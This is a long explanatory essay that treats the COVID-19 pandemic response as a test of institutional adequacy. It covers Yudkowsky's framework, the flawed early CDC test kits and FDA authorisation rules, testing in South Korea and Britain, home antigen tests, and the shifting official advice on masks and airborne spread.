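# The COVID-19 pandemic response as a test of civilizational adequacy

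## What it means to treat the pandemic as a test

COVID-19 is a respiratory disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2. Doctors in Wuhan, China, noticed unusual cases of pneumonia in December 2019, and within three months the virus had spread across the world. Governments closed schools and borders, and drug companies produced vaccines in under a year. Countries had reported almost seven million COVID-19 deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO) by May 2023, when it declared the global emergency over. Estimates of excess mortality, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected without the pandemic, are much higher.

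Some writers treat the pandemic response as evidence of how well societies handle large dangers that experts have foreseen. Many of them see advanced AI as the next such danger. They use the term "civilizational adequacy" for the degree to which a society's institutions do the beneficial things that are known and feasible.

### Adequacy and the ways it fails

The vocabulary comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on decision theory and AI risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017) announced that his book *Inadequate Equilibria* would come out in November 2017.

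Yudkowsky's example of a job done well is the pricing of large companies' shares. Anyone who thinks Microsoft stock is obviously underpriced should suspect that they are mistaken, because thousands of well-paid professionals look for such errors and any of them can profit by correcting one. Most institutions don't have this kind of scrutiny. When a central bank sets a bad policy, an outside economist may notice and publish the mistake but be unable to correct it or profit from knowing about it. So the mistake can last, and an amateur who thinks they have spotted it may be right. Yudkowsky defines adequacy for a particular task at a particular price. A society is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if it has left no obvious way of doing so unused. It can therefore be adequate at one task and inadequate at another, and a pandemic requires it to do many tasks at once.

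The book sorts the causes of inadequacy into three groups. In the first, the people who decide gain nothing from the better outcome. A landlord chooses the insulation but the tenant pays the heating bill, so an improvement that would repay its cost in two winters never happens. In the second, someone knows better but cannot convince whoever decides. Sellers of good and bad used cars all say their cars are good. Buyers cannot tell which ones are, so they offer low prices to cover the risk, and owners of good cars stop selling. In the third, people are stuck in an inadequate equilibrium, a stable situation in which everyone follows their incentives, the result is bad, and no one can fix it alone. Sellers advertise on Craigslist, a crude American classified-ads site, because buyers look there, and buyers look there because sellers advertise there. A better site could stay empty even if every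 user would gain from moving to it together. A subsidy might persuade the landlord, and a mechanic's certificate might convince the car buyer, but people will leave Craigslist only if they move together.

Real cases tend to mix these causes. Yudkowsky's longest example is the intravenous food that American hospitals gave to babies who could not digest normally. Its fat came from soybean oil, which Yudkowsky blames for liver and brain damage. In a clinical trial that the book cites, 49 babies with liver damage got soybean oil, and 12 died and 6 needed a new liver. Of the 42 who got fish oil, 3 died and 1 needed a new liver. Yet in 2012, by the book's account, only one American hospital offered the corrected formula, and the law forbade its sale across state lines. Nobody wished the babies harm, but researchers stood to gain little credit for a large confirming study, and the few people who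 understood the chemistry had no trustworthy way to make their warning stand out from all the others.

The book's other leading example has held up less well. Yudkowsky wrote that Japan's real output had been falling until the Bank of Japan began to print money on a large scale in 2013, and that it then grew by 2.3 percent. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official figures and found no fall before 2013 except during the Great Recession, and no clear change of trend afterwards. Barnett does not object to the looser policy itself, but the data do not contain the evidence Yudkowsky used to show that an outsider had known better than an institution. Claims that an institution is inadequate need as much checking as the institution does. They also need a realistic point of comparison, because every real society is inadequate next to an imaginary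 one of much cleverer people, and that standard cannot distinguish one real society from another.

### Why COVID-19 looked like a test

Governments had every chance to prepare for a pandemic. In September 2019, three months before the Wuhan cases, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board told them in *A World at Risk* (2019) to get ready for a fast-spreading, lethal respiratory pathogen. It wanted investment in new vaccines and surge manufacturing capacity, and a system for sharing the genome of any new pathogen immediately, and it set progress targets for September 2020. The board warned that such a pathogen might kill 50 to 80 million people, in a passage The Independent quoted in *World facing 'acute risk of devastating disease pandemics' which would kill millions* (2019). Governments had heard most of this before. According to *Experts detail global pandemic readiness gaps, offer steps*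 (2019), a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, the board found that they had carried out much earlier advice poorly or not at all, in "a cycle of panic and neglect".

The scale of that neglect became clearer in *COVID-19* (2021), a review of the international response by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO's member states had requested. The panel counted 16 reports from at least 11 high-level panels and commissions since the influenza pandemic of 2009, and found that governments had never implemented most of their recommendations. In 2016 a commission had proposed spending an extra $4.5 billion a year on preparedness, or less than $400 billion over the rest of the century, and estimated that pandemics could cost more than $6 trillion over the whole century. Specialists also knew what kind of virus to fear.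 SARS, a related coronavirus, killed 774 people in 2003, and screening and isolation stopped it because patients did not pass it on until several days after they felt ill. A virus that spread without symptoms, as SARS-CoV-2 did, would be far harder to contain.

The scale of the harm shows that the stakes were real. By late April 2021, two years before the emergency ended, the panel had counted more than 3 million deaths across 223 countries, territories and areas. It expected the world to lose $10 trillion of output by the end of that year.

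An earthquake or a reactor accident mostly tests one government, but COVID-19 confronted nearly all governments with the same problem within weeks, and they responded differently. Early in the pandemic, Anders Sandberg called this a valuable chance to compare what worked and what did not (*Pandemic ethics*, 2020). But governments copied one another and took advice from the WHO, so a hundred countries making the same mistake count as far fewer than a hundred independent observations.

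The pandemic also tested the beliefs of pessimists. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, a 2020 essay on what the pandemic implied about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or future), collects early forecasts, many from people who already thought civilization inadequate. One of them, Wei Dai, predicted on 1 March 2020 that between 190 and 760 million people would eventually die. Within months, forecasters at Good Judgment, a company that pools predictions, put the chance of more than 80 million deaths at 1 percent. Part of the gap arose because early data overstated how many patients would need a hospital. The essay attributes much of the rest to a mistake about how people behave. Pessimists had expected governments to plan badly, and many did, but they had not expected those governments to lock down whole countries once the danger was plain, or so many citizens to stay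 at home before being ordered to.

### Judging a decision by what people knew

A pandemic requires thousands of decisions, and almost any of them can look foolish later. A workable standard is that a decision counts as a failure if a better option was known, feasible and defensible on the evidence of the time. An option was known if somebody had proposed it, or another country had tried it, early enough to matter. It was feasible if the decision-maker had the legal power and the means, or could have got them in time. It was defensible if the case for it was stronger on the evidence then available, allowing for uncertainty and for how badly the option might have gone.

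Treating the pandemic as a test means judging decisions by the evidence behind them, not by their results. A minister who backs a drug against the evidence has decided badly even if the drug turns out to work. Good decisions can also look unnecessary afterwards, as Sandberg pointed out with the Y2K bug, the fault that threatened to upset computers on 1 January 2000. Engineers worked hard to prevent most of the damage, and many people now remember the bug as hype. Sandberg expected successful restrictions to look like an overreaction in the same way, and urged people to write down what they believed at particular dates, including anything that might later prove embarrassing.

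Official investigators have set themselves a similar rule. The Independent Panel acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight and that officials had acted in great uncertainty. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* assesses whether ministers' decisions were reasonable and rested on the best information available. The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, conceded in its announcement, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), that there was "often no right answer or good outcome". Hallett still summed up the British response as "too little, too late". The two remarks are compatible because a government with only bad options can still choose one weeks later than the evidence warranted.

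The WHO's first alarm shows how the standard separates a close decision from a clear failure. Chinese experts confirmed on 20 January 2020 that the virus passed from person to person. The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to recommend declaring an international emergency, and the WHO declared one a week later. The delay looks harmful in hindsight, but experts with the same facts disagreed, which suggests that the decision was close, and a close decision that turns out badly is weak evidence of inadequacy. (The rules also invite the affected country to present its views to the committee, so the split may not have been purely scientific.) The decade of unheeded advice on preparedness is a much clearer failure, because successive panels had described the better option, it would have cost little compared with the expected loss, and governments had years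 to act.

It also matters who failed. If a country's regulator forbids a useful test that neighbouring countries already use, the regulator has failed. The country has failed too if its ministers or legislators could overrule the regulator but don't. It is a failure of civilization only if most countries make the same avoidable mistake, or if the whole world depends on one body that makes it and nobody can work around that body. The wide differences between countries in this pandemic therefore count against sweeping verdicts, since civilization could plainly do whatever the best-performing country did. They also make the countries that did worse harder to excuse, because once one government has shown that a measure works, the others can hardly claim ignorance. Yudkowsky's thesis concerns the competence of humanity in general, but the book's main examples concern a single central bank and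 American medicine. Arguments about COVID-19 often make the same jump from one country to the world.

### From the genome to the end of the emergency

The January dates and figures below follow the Independent Panel's reconstruction of events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | The complete genome of the virus becomes public |
| 20 January 2020 | Chinese health experts confirm on national television that the virus spreads between people |
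| 23 January 2020 | Wuhan goes into lockdown, with 830 cases and 25 deaths on record |
| 30 January 2020 | The WHO declares an international emergency, its loudest alarm; 18 countries outside China have 98 cases |
| 11 March 2020 | The WHO describes the outbreak as a pandemic |
| 16 March 2020 | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
| 15 May 2020 | The US government announces Operation Warp Speed, its programme to fund vaccines and treatments and buy them in advance |
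| 27 July 2020 | Moderna, and Pfizer with its partner BioNTech, start their large final trials |
| 9 November 2020 | Pfizer and BioNTech announce that their vaccine prevents disease |
| 2 December 2020 | Britain authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine |
| 11 December 2020 | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises it for emergency use |
| 26 November 2021 | The WHO names Omicron, a new and very contagious variant |
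| 5 May 2023 | The WHO ends the international emergency |

### Vaccine trials and emergency authorization

The British authorisation came less than eleven months after the publication of the genome, and trials in people took up most of that time. Such trials run in three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the vaccine to a few dozen healthy adults, usually at several doses, to check for harmful reactions and see whether the body produces antibodies. Phase 2 involves hundreds of people, often including older ones, and helps researchers choose the dose and the interval between injections. These early trials are normally too small to show whether the vaccine prevents disease, because too few participants are exposed to the virus.

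That is the job of phase 3, which for COVID-19 meant tens of thousands of volunteers. A random draw decides who gets the vaccine and who gets a placebo, such as salt water, and as a rule neither the volunteers nor the doctors who assess them know which. Everyone then goes back to ordinary life, and the researchers count who falls ill. Efficacy is the share of disease that the vaccine prevents:

efficacy = 1 − (rate of illness with the vaccine ÷ rate of illness with the placebo)

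Suppose each group has 15,000 people, and 100 fall ill on the placebo but only 10 on the vaccine. The efficacy is 1 − 10/100, or 90 percent.

The researchers analyse the results once a preset number of participants have fallen ill, so the trial's length depends on how much virus is circulating. This may take many months in a town with few infections, but only weeks during a bad wave. The trial's size limits what they can learn about safety. If none of 15,000 vaccinated people has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95 percent confident only that it affects fewer than about 1 person in 5,000. Rarer harms come to light after millions of people have had the vaccine, so regulators keep monitoring its safety after they approve it. In normal times a company finishes one phase, studies the results and finds money for the next, and the whole sequence takes years.

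Even after a good phase 3 result, a company needs permission from the FDA before anyone in the United States can use its vaccine. Full approval requires substantial evidence of effectiveness, proof of safety and a detailed account of how the company makes the product. An emergency use authorization (EUA) allows the use of a medical product, such as a vaccine, test or treatment, in an emergency before full approval. The US health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify such authorizations. The FDA may then grant one if it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective, if the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks, and if no adequate approved alternative is available. "May be effective" is a low legal bar, and it leaves the FDA wide discretion over how much evidence to ask for. The FDA can ask for more evidence for an injection meant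 for millions of healthy people than for a drug meant for patients who are already dying. It can also attach conditions to an EUA or withdraw it. Britain's medicines regulator has a similar power to authorise a product temporarily.

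## The failure of early testing in the United States and Britain

A new respiratory virus can cause an illness that looks just like flu, so officials need a test to know who has it and how far it has spread. Early in 2020 laboratories relied on the PCR test, which detects a virus by copying short stretches of its genetic material. Technicians add primers, short strands of DNA that stick to either end of the chosen stretch, and a probe, which releases a glowing dye as the stretch is copied. Each round can double the number of copies, so forty rounds can turn one molecule into about a trillion. This makes the test extremely sensitive, but it also means that a trace of stray viral sequence in the ingredients can make pure water test positive.

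### How the American test failed

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, usually makes the first American test for a new disease. It sends kits to state and local public health laboratories, and commercial companies later take over most of the work. Its COVID-19 test looked for three stretches of one viral gene, called N1, N2 and N3. N1 and N2 matched only the new virus, while N3 also matched related coronaviruses, in case the new one mutated. A sample tested positive only if all three produced a fluorescent signal.

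The chronology below draws on three official investigations. The Office of the General Counsel at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) carried out the first and described it in *Summary of the Findings of the Immediate Office of the General Counsel's Investigation* (2020). The HHS Office of Inspector General later examined the FDA in *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) and the CDC in *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023).

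| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 January | The CDC's respiratory virus laboratory orders the ingredients for the final kits |
| 28 January | The bulk ingredients reach that laboratory for quality checks |
| 2 February | The kits leave for the distributor before the final checks are complete |
| 4 February | The health secretary declares that circumstances justify emergency tests; the FDA authorises the CDC's test, a day after receiving the full application |
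| 5 February | The distributor starts sending kits to state laboratories |
| About 8 February | Laboratories report that pure water is testing positive |
| 10 February | The CDC tells the FDA that 10 laboratories have trouble with N3 |
| 12 February | The count reaches 26 laboratories |
| 15 February | The CDC reports trouble with N1 too, and starts to consider ways of using the existing kits |
| 21 February | The FDA learns that only seven public health laboratories are using the test |
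| 24 February | The laboratories' association asks the FDA to let some of them use tests of their own |
| 26 February | The FDA lets laboratories drop N3 |
| 28 February | The CDC has sent improved kits to its network |
| 29 February | The FDA lets qualified laboratories start testing before it reviews their tests |

The state laboratories found the fault because they had to check each kit before using it on patients. The lawyers found no evidence that it gave any patient a wrong result. The CDC's own laboratory in Atlanta had a separate batch that worked, but for most of February other laboratories had to send it their samples, and the CDC restricted testing largely to people who had recently been in China or had been in contact with someone known to be infected. Testing under those criteria was unlikely to detect whether the virus was already spreading inside the United States.

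Investigators disagree about what went wrong with N3. The HHS lawyers concluded that someone had probably contaminated it with positive control material, the synthetic viral sequence laboratories use to check that a test works. They thought this had most likely happened in the respiratory virus laboratory, where staff had handled the material many times. An FDA official who visited the CDC in late February also blamed contamination and judged the design sound.

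CDC scientists later reached a different answer by sequencing what the faulty kits had copied. In *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus ... diagnostic panel*, Lee, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) found contamination in N1. The stray sequence differed from the virus in four small ways, and these differences matched a synthetic template the CDC had made at about the same time. They found no such template in N3, where the end of the probe stuck to the end of one of the primers, and the enzyme copied the joined strands and released the dye.

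Lee and colleagues found that N1 glowed in 2 percent of water samples tested with the shipped kits, and N3 in 97 percent. N3 also glowed with ingredients from an outside supplier and from an earlier CDC batch, though in no more than 2 percent of samples. Because the N3 fault appeared in three separate sets of ingredients, it was probably a design fault. That doesn't explain why the shipped batch was so much worse, and Lee and colleagues did not know the reason. Their account of N3 is still better supported than the lawyers', which rested mainly on interviews and on the point at which bad results first appeared. Both accounts place the contamination in the laboratory that checked the bulk ingredients. The inspector general's audit left open the possibility that it happened earlier, in the CDC laboratory that made the ingredients.

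### Why the CDC shipped a bad test

According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, the laboratory in charge did research on SARS and a related disease, MERS, with two or three scientists and a budget of at most $300,000 a year. It had no written procedures for making kits. The CDC's influenza division had people with the right experience because it produces a flu test every year. On 15 January the lead scientist asked for about 20 extra staff, mainly from that division, and got about 13, some part-time. The lead scientist therefore had to manage the project, take part in every stage, and later track down the fault.

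The shortage of space was just as harmful. The CDC laboratory that made the primers and probes normally refused to make synthetic viral sequence at the same time, because of the risk of contamination, but it agreed to make both under a strict protocol when outside suppliers could not deliver the sequence quickly enough. Staff also worked from two incompatible document systems and ended up with about four versions of the quality checks. They used one on the first small batch, put another in the FDA application, and sent a third to the state laboratories. The CDC said that using the wrong version helped the faults go unnoticed.

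Senior officials constantly asked when the test would be ready, but none of them supervised how the laboratory was making it. The leaders of the centre responsible told the auditors that most of them were not scientists and that they had trusted the people doing the work. Time pressure explains much of this, but the weaknesses predated the pandemic. The CDC had written a quality manual for its infectious disease laboratories in 2013 but had never set a deadline for them to follow it.

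The CDC produced a working kit within two months of the genome's publication, though it had no samples of the virus when it began. A faulty first batch is an ordinary risk of working that fast. The slow repair is harder to excuse. N3 was only insurance against mutation, yet 18 days passed between the first complaints and permission to do without it. Laboratories could not drop N3 on their own, because an emergency use authorisation obliges them to run a test exactly as the FDA has authorised it. The CDC concentrated on making replacements until mid-February, and the FDA agreed to dropping N3 once the CDC had supplied data showing that the results would not suffer.

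### Why other laboratories could not fill the gap

An American hospital laboratory can normally design a test, check that it works and use it on the hospital's own patients. The FDA claimed authority over such tests but rarely used it, and a separate federal programme certified the laboratories. The declaration of 4 February was intended to make testing easier by allowing the FDA to grant EUAs for COVID-19 tests. But the FDA also took the view that a hospital laboratory now needed an EUA before it could test patients for the new virus, which added a hurdle for some of the laboratories best able to help.

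The FDA's requirements were hard for a hospital to meet. Applicants had to show that their tests worked on samples of the virus, and most could not get suitable material until mid or late March. Of 226 developers who told the HHS Office of Inspector General that they had looked for such material, 173 said it was at least somewhat challenging to obtain. The FDA also required paper applications until sometime in February. Alex Greninger, a virologist at the University of Washington, emailed his application that month and learned that he had to mail a hard copy too. Many other laboratories did not know that they were allowed to apply.

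The FDA thought the country had enough tests. It dealt with test developers, not with the laboratories that run the tests, and it assumed that dozens of public health laboratories were using the CDC's kit. Press reports led it to doubt this. When the FDA asked the CDC on 21 February, the CDC said that seven were using the kit, and that these and its own laboratory in Atlanta were meeting the nation's needs. The federal government had no plan for a failure of the CDC's test, and the FDA authorized no other test until 29 February, although private developers had been in touch with it since January.

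The FDA's delay in letting laboratories use their own tests meets the report's standard of failure better than the faulty kit does. A better option was known by 24 February, when the laboratories' association proposed it, and the FDA had the power to adopt it, since it adopted a version five days later. Qualified laboratories could then check their own tests, notify the FDA and start work, as long as they applied for an EUA within 15 business days. Seven had done so after a week, 65 by late March and 245 by 11 May. The FDA might have made the same change on 10 February, when it learned that the only authorised test was failing.

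### The Seattle Flu Study

Helen Chu, an infectious disease doctor at the University of Washington, was unusually well placed to find out whether the virus was spreading. She helped lead the Seattle Flu Study, which had been collecting nasal swabs from people with coughs and fevers across the Seattle area. The first confirmed American case had been found nearby, on 20 January. Sheri Fink and Mike Baker of The New York Times reported in March 2020 that state and federal officials repeatedly refused Chu's team permission to test its swabs for the coronavirus.

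On 25 February the team began testing without permission. It soon found the virus in a local teenager who had not travelled abroad, and told the health authorities so that the teenager could stay away from school. Because the virus's genome closely resembled that of the January case, the team's geneticists inferred that it had been spreading undetected for about six weeks. Later work suggested that the Seattle outbreak came from a separate arrival after January, but the virus had still been circulating locally before anyone noticed. In early March state regulators told the team to stop testing.

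The officials had reasons. The study's laboratory was a research laboratory without the certificate that federal rules require for testing patients, and its volunteers had agreed to a study of flu. A false positive could have led a school to close unnecessarily. But surveillance, in which a team looks for a virus in a community without giving results to individuals, did not need an emergency use authorization. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Work with the Tri-Agency Task Force for Emergency Diagnostics* records that academics and doctors were confused about this. Officials could have encouraged the study to test its swabs anonymously and send any positives to a certified laboratory for confirmation. Chu's team would have had its warning days or weeks earlier, and nobody would have had to act on an unconfirmed result.

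### What happened when the FDA loosened the rules

Problems in the months after February showed that the FDA's caution had a sound basis. Of the first seven laboratories to use the new policy, one withdrew its test because of contamination, and three others had tests with problems in their design or in the evidence that they worked. The FDA later analysed 125 applications from laboratories that had made their own tests and found such problems in 82. The HHS Office of Inspector General could not establish how much harm resulted. A flaw in an application does not always mean wrong results for patients, but some people may have received wrong results for weeks before the FDA found the problems.

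Antibody tests were much worse. They detect signs of past infection in the blood and cannot diagnose a current one. On 16 March the FDA let developers sell them without an EUA if they had checked the tests themselves, notified the agency and supplied certain information. By the end of April 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market, some falsely advertised as able to diagnose COVID-19 or as FDA-approved. On 4 May the FDA again required developers to apply for an EUA, and by November it had removed 167 tests from its list. Government scientists evaluated many of the tests whose developers applied, and two-thirds of the applications lacked adequate evidence of performance. FDA officials have since called their March policy "flawed".

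Even a fairly accurate antibody test can give more false positives than true ones when few people have had the disease. Suppose 20 people in a town of 1,000 have been infected, and a test detects all of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. Testing the whole town would give 69 positive results, 49 of them false. Someone who trusted a false positive might have stopped taking precautions without having any immunity.

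This is good evidence against letting anyone sell an unreviewed test, but weaker evidence against the rule change of 29 February, which applied only to laboratories qualified for complex work and still required them to submit their data. In February the alternative to an imperfect hospital test was often no test. Loosening the rules did greatly increase the FDA's workload, though. Its microbiology staff normally handle about 100 test applications a year, but were soon getting more than 100 a month. One senior reviewer estimated that 80 percent needed revision.

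By then laboratories were also running out of swabs and chemicals, which the national stockpile did not hold, and the military flew in swabs from northern Italy. Faster authorization alone could not have solved these shortages. Researchers at Yale later developed SalivaDirect, a saliva test that did not need swabs.

### South Korea and Britain

South Korea, by contrast, turned to private companies from the start. An outbreak of MERS in 2015 had exposed a shortage of tests there, and the government had since created a fast procedure for authorising them in an emergency. On 27 January 2020, when the country had four known cases, health officials called about 20 companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station, asked them for a test and promised quick approval, Reuters reported that March. The regulator authorised the first commercial kit on 4 February, the same day the FDA authorised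 the CDC's, and a second company's kit just over a week later.

By the end of February, South Korea was running around 10,000 tests a day, many of them at drive-through sites, and by mid-March it could run up to 20,000 a day. It tested more than 290,000 people in the seven weeks after the railway station meeting. The United States, with six times the population, had run about 60,000 tests by then. South Korea was lucky to have a strong diagnostics industry, and its officials accepted some risk that an early kit would perform badly. But they used several manufacturers, so a bad batch from any one of them would not have stopped testing across the country.

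Britain had a working test but too little laboratory capacity. Evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) indicates that Public Health England, the national health agency, had developed the test in early January 2020. But by 8 March laboratories could process only 2,100 tests a day, or about 31 per million people. South Korea was doing roughly six times as many per head. British capacity reached about 5,000 a day in mid-March and 10,949 by 27 March.

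On 12 March the British government stopped trying to contain the virus and moved to delaying its spread. It told people with symptoms to isolate for seven days, and laboratories gave priority to groups such as hospital patients and frontline health workers, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) heard. Widespread community testing stopped just as the epidemic was starting to grow rapidly.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026) published its Module 7 report on 19 November 2026. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the report blames the halt on a lack of coordinated laboratory capacity. Ministers then had little data on how the virus was spreading when they most needed it. University, hospital and private laboratories could have helped, and the national programme set up in late March and April did bring them in. The government reached its target of 100,000 tests a day at the end of April, although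 it counted kits posted but not yet used. This rapid growth suggests that much of the capacity could have been available earlier if someone had been responsible for organising it.

More tests alone would not have contained the virus. The inquiry also found that people asked to isolate got too little money and practical help, which made it harder for them to comply. It recommends a single system for testing, tracing and isolation across the United Kingdom. In *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7*, De Souza (2026) welcomes the plan on behalf of local public health directors but writes that national officials must develop it with local government. The directors also want data down to postcode level, because they struggled during the pandemic to see what was happening in their own areas.

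### Cheap tests for use at home

By the summer of 2020 the United States was running hundreds of thousands of PCR tests a day, but many people waited a week for a result. Michael Mina, then an epidemiologist at Harvard, argued for using antigen tests, which detect the virus's proteins on a paper strip and can give a result in 15 minutes without a laboratory. He thought manufacturers could make the strips for about a dollar each. Antigen tests are less sensitive than PCR because they do not multiply the material they detect, but Mina said the lower sensitivity mattered little if people tested themselves often.

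Mina's argument depends on how fast the virus grows. A strip may need 100 times as much virus as PCR, but early in an infection the amount in the nose can rise that much in about a day. PCR can also stay positive for weeks after a person stops being infectious, because it picks up leftover fragments. Suppose someone takes a PCR test every seven days and waits three days for each result. On average they will learn of an infection 3.5 + 3 = 6.5 days after PCR could first have detected it. With a strip every three days, and the extra day for the virus to reach a level the strip can detect, they will learn of it after about 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 days, when most of their infectious period may still be ahead. Mina, Daniel Larremore and colleagues also concluded from a published model that frequency and speed matter more than sensitivity for screening.

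Regulators treated the strips as medical devices for diagnosing a patient and compared them with PCR. The FDA gave developers of antigen tests no template for their applications until 11 May 2020, and some developers told the HHS Office of Inspector General that the FDA's demands kept changing. In August the FDA authorised a $5 strip from the manufacturer Abbott, but only for use by health workers. In December it gave emergency authorisation to the first test that Americans could buy without a prescription and use entirely at home, which cost about $30. It authorised Abbott's strip for the same use at the end of March 2021. By then German supermarkets were selling home tests for about €5 each, and a few days later England offered everyone two free tests a week.

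The FDA had some reason to doubt the strips. In late 2020, researchers in Liverpool gave people without symptoms both a strip test and a PCR test, and the strips caught only 40 percent of the infections that PCR found. They caught about 90 percent of the infections with the most virus, which fits Mina's argument, but a single negative result did not guarantee safety. The maker of the $30 American test recalled about two million units in 2021 because of false positives.

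Evidence that mass testing reduces infections is encouraging but hard to interpret. Slovakia tested most of its adults with rapid antigen tests in the autumn of 2020, and where it repeated the exercise a week later, the share testing positive had fallen by more than half. The government had imposed other restrictions at the same time, so testing alone does not explain the fall. Even if test strips could not end the epidemic, making them widely available was justified as long as they were more useful than a PCR result that arrived a week late. A regulator could have required clear instructions to repeat the test. When the Omicron variant arrived in late 2021, American pharmacies ran out of home tests. The federal government began taking orders for free ones in January 2022, about a year and a half after Mina began campaigning for them.

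## Changing advice on masks and airborne spread

Masks, like home tests, were cheap, and people could use them without seeing a doctor. How much they help depends on how the virus spreads. The leading health agencies initially made firm statements about both masks and transmission that they later had to withdraw.

### The mask advice and the reasons for it

On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to "STOP BUYING MASKS!" He said that masks were "NOT effective" at keeping the general public from catching the virus, and that a shortage in hospitals would put health workers and their communities at risk (10News, 2020). Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, made both points on *60 Minutes* on 8 March. According to Quillette's *Masking Uncertainty in Public Health* (2023), the director of the CDC and the health secretary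 also made them.

The CDC reversed the advice on 3 April. Its *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings* (2020) cited recent studies showing that many infected people have no symptoms. According to Live Science's *Everyone should wear face 'masks' in public, CDC now recommends*, Adams explained that the earlier advice was about whether a mask protects a healthy wearer. The new advice was based on source control, which means stopping infected people, including those who feel well, from passing the virus on.

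On 5 June the WHO began advising governments to encourage the public to wear fabric masks, a change it attributed to studies from the preceding weeks, the NZ Herald reported. Until then it had cited the lack of randomised trials in the community and a fear that masks would give people a false sense of security. Officials had been open from the start about their doubts and about hospital supply, but spread without symptoms became the official reason for masks only in April.

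### Droplets, aerosols and the 5-micron cutoff

People release particles of fluid in many sizes when they breathe, talk or cough. The largest, which health agencies call droplets, fall to the ground within a metre or two and infect someone only by landing in the eyes, nose or mouth. The smallest, called aerosols, drift on air currents, so people can breathe them in across a room. Distance and handwashing protect fairly well against droplets, but protecting against aerosols requires fresh or filtered air and masks that fit closely.

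On 28 March 2020 the WHO announced on social media, "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne", and called claims to the contrary misinformation. It made an exception for certain medical procedures, such as putting a breathing tube into a patient. Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022) write in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* that many scientists already thought airborne spread likely.

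Part of the disagreement was about the size that separates droplets from aerosols. WHO and CDC guidance put it at a diameter of 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) and assumed that anything larger soon fell. The true boundary is far higher. In still air, a small particle's falling time is inversely proportional to the square of its diameter. A particle of 10 microns takes about 10 minutes to fall two metres, so one of 5 microns takes about 40 minutes and one of 1 micron about 16 hours. A particle must measure around 100 microns to fall within seconds. William Wells, an engineer at Harvard, had published roughly that figure in 1934.

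Randall, Ewing and colleagues (2021), in *How did we get here*, traced the 5-micron figure by following citations back from modern guidelines. The citations often led to Wells, whose 1934 papers do not mention 5 microns. The figure seems to come from research on workplace air in the 1930s and 1940s, which suggested that only particles of 1 to 5 microns reach the deepest part of the lungs. That matters for tuberculosis, which has to infect the deep lung. In 1962 researchers reported that they had piped air from a tuberculosis ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years. About three animals a month caught the disease, while none did in a control group whose air had passed under ultraviolet light. Tuberculosis became the standard example of an airborne disease. Randall and colleagues believe that at around that time writers confused the particle size that reaches the deep lung with the size that stays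 airborne. They found no document in which anyone makes this mistake explicitly, so the last step is an inference.

An older mistake, made in 1910 by the influential American health officer Charles Chapin, probably did more damage. Chapin argued that because diseases pass most easily between people who are close together, contact and droplets must carry them. But aerosols are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, just as cigarette smoke is thickest near the smoker, so infection at close range fits either explanation. Chapin also had a practical motive, because he had found that he couldn't teach people to avoid contact while they believed the air was dangerous. Jimenez and colleagues find the same faulty inference in the WHO's reasoning in March 2020.

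The WHO's experts had some arguments for their position. They expected an airborne disease to be extremely contagious, as measles is, and people often shared a room with a COVID-19 patient without catching it. Jimenez and colleagues reply that tuberculosis spreads only through the air and is less contagious than COVID-19, and that infected people differ enormously in how much virus they breathe out. They also object to a WHO-commissioned review that accepted only live virus in air samples as evidence, because nobody had found live tuberculosis bacteria or measles virus that way. These replies are convincing, but many of the people making them were parties to the dispute. Four of the five people who wrote *How did we get here* also worked on the later paper, so the two histories are not independent.

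In July 2020, 239 scientists sent public health agencies an open letter asking them to recognise airborne spread. The agencies moved slowly, by the dates that the two histories give:

| Date | Official position |
|---|---|
| 28 March 2020 | The WHO denies that the virus is airborne |
| July 2020 | The WHO concedes that airborne spread is possible but thinks it unlikely |
| September 2020 | The CDC accepts airborne spread on its website, then removes the text three days later |
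| October 2020 | The CDC starts to use the words "airborne" and "aerosol" |
| November 2020 | The WHO promotes ventilation without explaining why |
| 30 April 2021 | The WHO states that aerosols are important, but avoids the word "airborne" |
| 7 May 2021 | The CDC acknowledges that breathing in aerosols is important |
| December 2021 | The WHO states on one web page that airborne spread matters at short and long range |

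### What followed for ventilation, distancing and cleaning

The most visible rule was to keep a fixed distance from other people. The WHO recommended 1 metre, Australia 1.5 and the United States, Canada and Britain 2. Distance does reduce infection, because exhaled air thins out as it spreads, but no distance makes a badly ventilated room safe. Under the droplet theory, two people 2 metres apart indoors could take off their masks, and being outdoors offered no advantage. Hospitals following WHO advice reserved N95 respirators, which seal against the face and filter out small particles, for the few procedures thought to produce aerosols. Staff wore looser surgical masks for other contact with COVID-19 patients.

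Schools and other institutions also spent heavily on disinfecting surfaces, which does little against an airborne virus. Jimenez and colleagues put spending on plexiglass barriers in schools at billions of dollars, and cite research suggesting that the barriers could make matters worse. Opening a window was free, but better ventilation systems and respirators for every health worker were expensive, which may help explain why governments preferred to tell people to wash their hands.

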